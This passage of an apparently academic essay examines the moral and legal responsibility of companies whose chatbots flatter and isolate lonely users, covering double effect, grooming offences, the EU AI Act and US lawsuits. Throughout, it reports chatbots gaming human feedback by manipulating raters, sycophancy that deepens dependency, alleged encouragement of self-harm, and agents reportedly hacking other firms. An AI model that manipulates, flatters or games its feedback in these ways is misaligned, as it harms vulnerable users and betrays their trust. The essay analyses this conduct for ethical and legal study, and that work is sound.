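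None of these experiments compares a chatbot with a person who sends the same messages. Murray and Lombrozo's non-human causes included robots, but the main analysis grouped them with animals and objects. Researchers could make this comparison by showing people the messages sent to the lonely user and attributing them to Victor, Grace or a chatbot. They should ask separately whether anyone wronged her, whether anyone is to blame and whether somebody should stop the messages. A single question about blame would miss people who think that nobody is to blame but that the company should change the chatbot at once.

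### Makers who find out and carry on

Suppose that in March David's analysts tell him that the users his chatbot agrees with most are seeing less of their friends. As a test, he gives a random group of users a less flattering version, and they keep up their friendships better. David now knows what Ben knew from the start, so if he changes nothing, he can no longer call the effect an accident.

Scanlon's paper helps to explain what has changed. A person who knowingly causes an effect may not be aiming at it, but unless he is irrational, he evidently doesn't regard it as a conclusive reason to stop. Until March, the users' isolation didn't show how David weighed their friendships against his ratings, but his decision to continue does. Lillehammer attributes to Scanlon the view that blaming someone means judging that his reasons for acting reveal attitudes that damage his relations with others,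 and changing our attitude to him accordingly. The user could stop trusting the chatbot without supposing that it had such attitudes, but she would now have grounds to blame David.

This doesn't mean David must switch the chatbot off immediately, since some users may depend on it and a sudden withdrawal could hurt them. But even the doctrine of double effect, which is relatively lenient about side effects, requires the good to be worth the harm. Michael Walzer argues that people who foresee causing harm must also be willing to take on extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. If the less flattering version reduces return visits, David should be prepared to accept that. He could easily defend keeping the current version running for a few weeks while he tests a better one, but not for a year because the company is growing.

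Knowledge alone doesn't make David like Anna, who wants users to be isolated. But suppose he later has to choose between two versions, one of which brings 3% more people back, and his analysts find that the whole gain comes from users who have stopped seeing their friends. If he chooses that version for the gain, he is relying on their isolation to get it. He might insist that he intends only the return visits. Philosophers have not agreed on how to decide when a harm is so close to someone's chosen means that he must intend the harm too, which they call the problem of closeness.

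Quinn's version of double effect avoids the problem because it applies when someone deliberately involves people in something because their involvement would serve his purpose, and the harm comes at least partly from that involvement. David meets both conditions, so he needs a stronger justification than he would for an ordinary side effect, even if he sincerely regrets the harm. The test is rather broad, since it may also cover a gym that signs up members for their fees and occasionally injures one. But a gym can usually justify the risk by how much its members benefit, and it doesn't earn more from the members it injures.

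One unhappy user's complaint would not have put David in this position, because some people will become isolated whatever product they use. A pattern across many users would have, especially if there was a plausible explanation and a practical way to test it. Once he had good reason to suspect the pattern, he couldn't protect himself by refusing to run the test, because that would make him like Carla, who releases a chatbot without looking into a problem she suspects.

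Klenk would find fault with David even earlier, because he regards a manipulator's indifference to reasons as a kind of negligence. If David chose a thumbs-up score without asking whether it rewarded good advice, he was negligent in this sense before anyone had shown him any harm. That seems right as a criticism of how he designed the chatbot, but it is milder than the criticism he deserves if he carries on after March.

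Grace can stop being innocent in the same way. If the user's sister told Grace how isolated the user had become, and Grace sent the user another message that evening about how little those friends deserved her, we could no longer excuse Grace as a well-meaning enthusiast. This would be true even if the message were word for word the same as one she had sent in February.

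## What the law requires: purpose or effect

Grooming offences generally depend on what an adult was trying to do to a child, but a company may be liable for a manipulative or badly designed product even if nobody there wanted to harm anyone.

### Grooming offences

Under section 15 of the UK's *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, an adult commits an offence if, after earlier contact with a child under 16, he meets or travels to meet the child, intending to commit a sexual offence against them. According to the official notes, the earlier contact could simply be swimming lessons, and the intended offence doesn't have to happen. If two swimming teachers each set off to meet a pupil after a term of lessons, and only one plans to abuse her, only that teacher has committed the offence, even if he turns back halfway. Parliament has since amended the section, but the amended version, *Sexual offences* (2010),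 still requires intent to commit an offence. *Engaging In Sexual Communication With A Child*, from Kangs Solicitors, describes the separate offence of sexual communication with a child that the UK added in 2017.

The Lanzarote Convention, a European treaty on protecting children from sexual exploitation, was the first international legal instrument to define grooming. Its Article 23, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Solicitation of Children for Sexual Purposes*, covers adults who propose a meeting online and then take practical steps towards it. *An analysis of child sexual grooming legislation in the United States* (Kaylor, Winters and colleagues, 2022) compares the wording of federal and state laws.

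| Law | What the adult does | Wording on purpose or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 15 | Meets a child under 16, or travels to do so, after earlier contact | "intends to do anything to or in respect of" the child that would be an offence |
| UK, section 15A | Communicates sexually with a child under 16, or encourages the child to do so | "for the purpose of obtaining sexual gratification" |
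| Lanzarote Convention, Article 23 | Proposes a meeting online and takes steps towards it | "for the purpose of committing" a sexual offence |
| US federal law | Persuades or entices someone under 18 into illegal sexual activity | "knowingly" |
| Colorado | Invites a child under 15 into a vehicle, building or secluded place | "with the intent to commit sexual assault or unlawful sexual contact" |

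Kaylor and colleagues, citing a 2019 article, report that 42 U.S. states had anti-grooming laws. They also cite a 2017 review of 196 countries, which found that 63 had some legislation on grooming. Some American laws require an intention to commit abuse, while others make it a crime to knowingly solicit a child for sexual activity. Under the solicitation laws, prosecutors have less to prove about what the adult planned to do next, but someone who knowingly asks a child for sex has usually made his purpose clear.

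Lawmakers rely on purpose here because they want police to be able to act before any abuse occurs. At that stage, an abuser's acts may look like ordinary kindness, but his purpose connects them to the harm. Without the purpose requirement, a law broad enough to catch him would also catch the innocent swimming teacher. Thomson and Scanlon, who doubt that a bad purpose can make an otherwise acceptable act wrong, could still support such laws, since a purpose is good evidence of what someone will do next.

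Prosecutors often have to infer the purpose from what the adult did. In American cases where no abuse has taken place, they must show that the adult intended to commit abuse and took a "substantial step" towards it, which is more than preparation but less than the last act before the crime. According to Kaylor and colleagues, successful prosecutions seem to rely heavily on evidence that the adult exposed the child to sexual content or touching. Some juries were not convinced of the adult's intent when there were only online conversations. So the pattern of trust, isolation and desensitization matters in court mainly as evidence of purpose.

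This makes these offences hard to apply to the chatbots that parents and lawyers have accused of grooming. Suppose a companion chatbot drifts into sexual role-play with a 14-year-old. Section 15A applies to an adult who communicates for sexual gratification, and neither the chatbot nor a company that wants more subscribers fits that description. The company may have broken other laws, but probably not this one. Because the lonely user is an adult, these laws wouldn't protect her even from Victor, the fraudster who grooms her in the everyday sense by befriending her to take her savings.

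### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

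The two quoted phrases are hard to reconcile. On a strict reading, somebody has to use a manipulative technique on purpose, and "effect" means only that they needn't have intended the particular distortion that followed. Anna, who built her chatbot to isolate users, could break the ban, but David, who didn't know his chatbot would isolate them, could not. On a looser reading, a bad enough effect breaks the ban whatever anyone intended.

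The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* adopt something close to the looser reading. The Commission reads "purposefully manipulative" as describing techniques that "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. It says the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A company's intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary; the objective may belong to the system itself.

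The Commission describes two ways a system could learn to manipulate people without its maker intending it. One is through training data that contain many examples of manipulation, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues. The other is through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which a system can "game" by manipulating the people who give the feedback. Something very similar happened with the gameable users that Williams and colleagues simulated, and may have happened with David's chatbot.

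This is broader than the explanatory condition that Pepp and colleagues propose. A model that merely copied guilt trips from novels might fail that condition, because their effect on its users played no part in how it learned them. The Commission would still count the guilt trips as a learned manipulative technique.

The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. So incidental behaviour might count as "purposeful" only if the company was careless. That is a strange use of the word, but it gives companies a good reason to take precautions.

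In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot meant to help people live healthily exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water, which could foreseeably cause a heart attack. If the company failed to take appropriate steps to prevent this, the ban applies even if it never wanted it to happen. Another example is a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour.

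The lonely user's case is much less clear. Psychological harm counts, and the Commission recognizes that it can build up slowly, but losing evenings with friends might not be significant enough. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Someone would have to show a plausible link between the chatbot's flattery and the harm, and experiments so far have found only small effects over a few weeks. Authorities may consider how a system affects a particular person when the average user is a poor guide, for instance because the manipulation is personalized, and that would help her case.

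A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, a list that doesn't include loneliness by itself.

The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The page also notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise reads the ban as applying when nobody intends to manipulate, but a court could still take "purposefully" more literally. In July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation that added new prohibitions from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the addition as a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual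 intimate content or child sexual abuse material, and still lists harmful manipulation among the prohibited practices.

Enforcement has not yet settled what "purposefully" means. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, not because of manipulation.

### Unfair practices and defective products

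Consumer law in the EU depends even less on purpose. According to the European Commission, authorities applying the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a purchase or other transaction, not that it distorted anyone's behaviour. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts that decision. A web page that wins an automated A/B test by making an offer seem about to expire could therefore be unfair even if its designer never noticed the false deadline. The directive fits the lonely user less well because the chatbot mostly changed how she spent her evenings, although renewing a subscription is a transaction.

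American product liability also allows people to sue without proving a bad purpose. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, quote the standard summary that a product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, its design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. Courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. If the less flattering version that David tested was nearly as useful and better for people's friendships, the original design would be hard to defend.

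Courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, and people harmed by it had to prove negligence. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, report that courts have started to examine AI systems as designed products with foreseeable uses, and cite a 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against the maker of Character.AI. If that continues, a plaintiff may need to show what was wrong with the training or safeguards, but not what the engineers intended.

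In October 2026, Kentucky's attorney general revealed allegations that the state had redacted from its January lawsuit against Character.AI. The state alleges that in 2025 some of the company's chatbots encouraged people to starve or injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Some of the users were allegedly children, but the lawsuit doesn't give the users' ages in these conversations, and the circumstances are unclear.

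The allegation most relevant to what the company knew is that a user emailed its help centre in March 2025 to complain that a chatbot had mocked their mental health and urged them towards suicide. If true, the company had received a warning about at least one conversation. One email doesn't show that managers knew of a pattern, or that anyone had read the message. But a mother had already sued the company in 2024, alleging that its chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, so the company had a strong reason to look for similar cases.

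Even if the allegations are true, they may not be evidence of what optimization does. People don't usually reward insults with a thumbs up, and the chatbots may have been playing cruel characters. This might not matter for a defective design claim, because a company can be responsible for unsafe role-play whether or not training rewarded it.

Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and introduced tools for users at risk of self-harm. These changes suggest the company could have made the product safer, but they are not an admission that the earlier design was defective, since companies also improve safe products. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't. When Oberoi wrote, it was unclear when the case would end or whether the company would face any legal consequences.

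On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, particularly to parents. The states cite whistleblowers and others inside the company as evidence that it should have known of the dangers.

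The states also allege that OpenAI's purpose was to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. As evidence, they cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion. This is the weakest part of the argument, at least if it rests on sycophancy alone, because models can flatter people before any training on approval, and OpenAI withdrew its most notorious flattering update within days.

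OpenAI said in 2025, before these lawsuits, that it does not aim to hold people's attention and that it did not intend the flattery. Those statements conflict with the allegation about purpose. They conflict much less with the main charge, because a company can sincerely want its product to be safe and still tell parents that it is safer than the evidence supports.

The closest precedents come from social media. In August 2026, Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of its platforms. Bernard and Hendrix find that the states' claims about engagement and dependency closely resemble earlier claims against social media companies. A settlement shows that a company preferred an agreement to the risk of a trial. It is not a court finding that the company deliberately addicted anyone.

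Other social media cases have reached verdicts totalling $375 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. She also reports that Character.AI has settled litigation and that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Those rulings remove a defence, but they don't establish that a chatbot was defective or that anyone meant it to cause harm.

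### Risky agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin want courts to stop looking for real intentions in AI systems. They compare an AI program to an agent who acts on someone else's behalf and creates risks but has no intentions. In their view, the people and companies behind the program should be responsible for those risks.

Ayres and Balkin recommend two methods that courts already use for people and corporations. A court can ascribe an intention, which for AI would mean presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can apply an objective standard, which doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, the court would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

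One argument is that the usual reason for examining a person's state of mind doesn't apply to software. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making threats had some understanding that the messages were threatening. Otherwise, fear of prosecution might stop people from saying things that are legal. A chatbot has no such fear and no political freedom to protect. This is persuasive about the chatbot, but the company that runs it might still become too cautious. If the company could be liable whenever a conversation about a friendship went badly, it might stop the chatbot from discussing friendships at all, and some lonely people would lose good advice.

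Ayres and Balkin consider a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They would ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested the system, filtered out harmful replies and kept it up to date. They see no point in asking whether the chatbot was malicious. A warning to users wouldn't excuse a careless design. In the lonely user's case, the same approach means David should have checked whether his thumbs-up score rewarded replies that isolated people. Telling users that the chatbot sometimes flatters them would not have been enough.

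Ascribing intentions is more awkward. Ayres and Balkin quote a principle of American tort law that treats people as having wanted a result if they knew it was certain, or substantially certain, to happen. Ben expects some lonely users to withdraw from their friends, and with a million users he could be practically certain that at least a few will. But a carmaker is equally certain that some of its customers will die in crashes, and nobody thinks it wants them to. It would be more accurate to find Ben careless than to presume he intended the harm.

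The problem would be worse with grooming. If a court presumed that a chatbot had intended a foreseeable conversation, it could call the chatbot a groomer even though nobody had planned any abuse. Most people would take that as a finding about someone's purpose. A finding that the company had negligently exposed a child to sexual messages would be clearer and could justify the same compensation.

Gervais and Nay object to the view that AI systems can't have intentions in law, which they call "metaphysical denial", citing Ayres and Balkin as an example. They argue that legal intent has never simply described a person's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced it because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. So a court could treat an AI system's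 conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the system is conscious.

Ayres and Balkin, like Gervais and Nay, would let courts ascribe intentions to AI systems and want human beings to remain responsible. The two pairs differ mainly on how much attention a court should pay to the system's behaviour. Gervais and Nay think persistence is legally relevant, so they ran experiments on whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures. On their approach, a chatbot that found a new way to keep a lonely user at home whenever an old one failed might count as acting intentionally, while one that simply agreed with her might not. She would have a similar complaint against the company in both cases, so the standard of reasonable care seems more useful for compensation.

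That standard depends on what a company could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that it would misplace responsibility to excuse developers who claim they couldn't have predicted a harm because the system caused it in a novel or obscure way. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely it has to be described. David could have predicted that rewarding approval might produce flattery and that some lonely people would come to rely on it, but not that a particular woman would turn down an invitation after a friend cancelled dinner.

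The lonely user would still have to persuade a court that she had suffered a legal injury. The states' lawsuits mostly concern physical harm or things that could lead to it, such as violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice. She has lost touch with friends she says she no longer misses. A court could calculate what she spent on her subscription, but would find it much harder to put a value on a friendship she sincerely says she doesn't want back.
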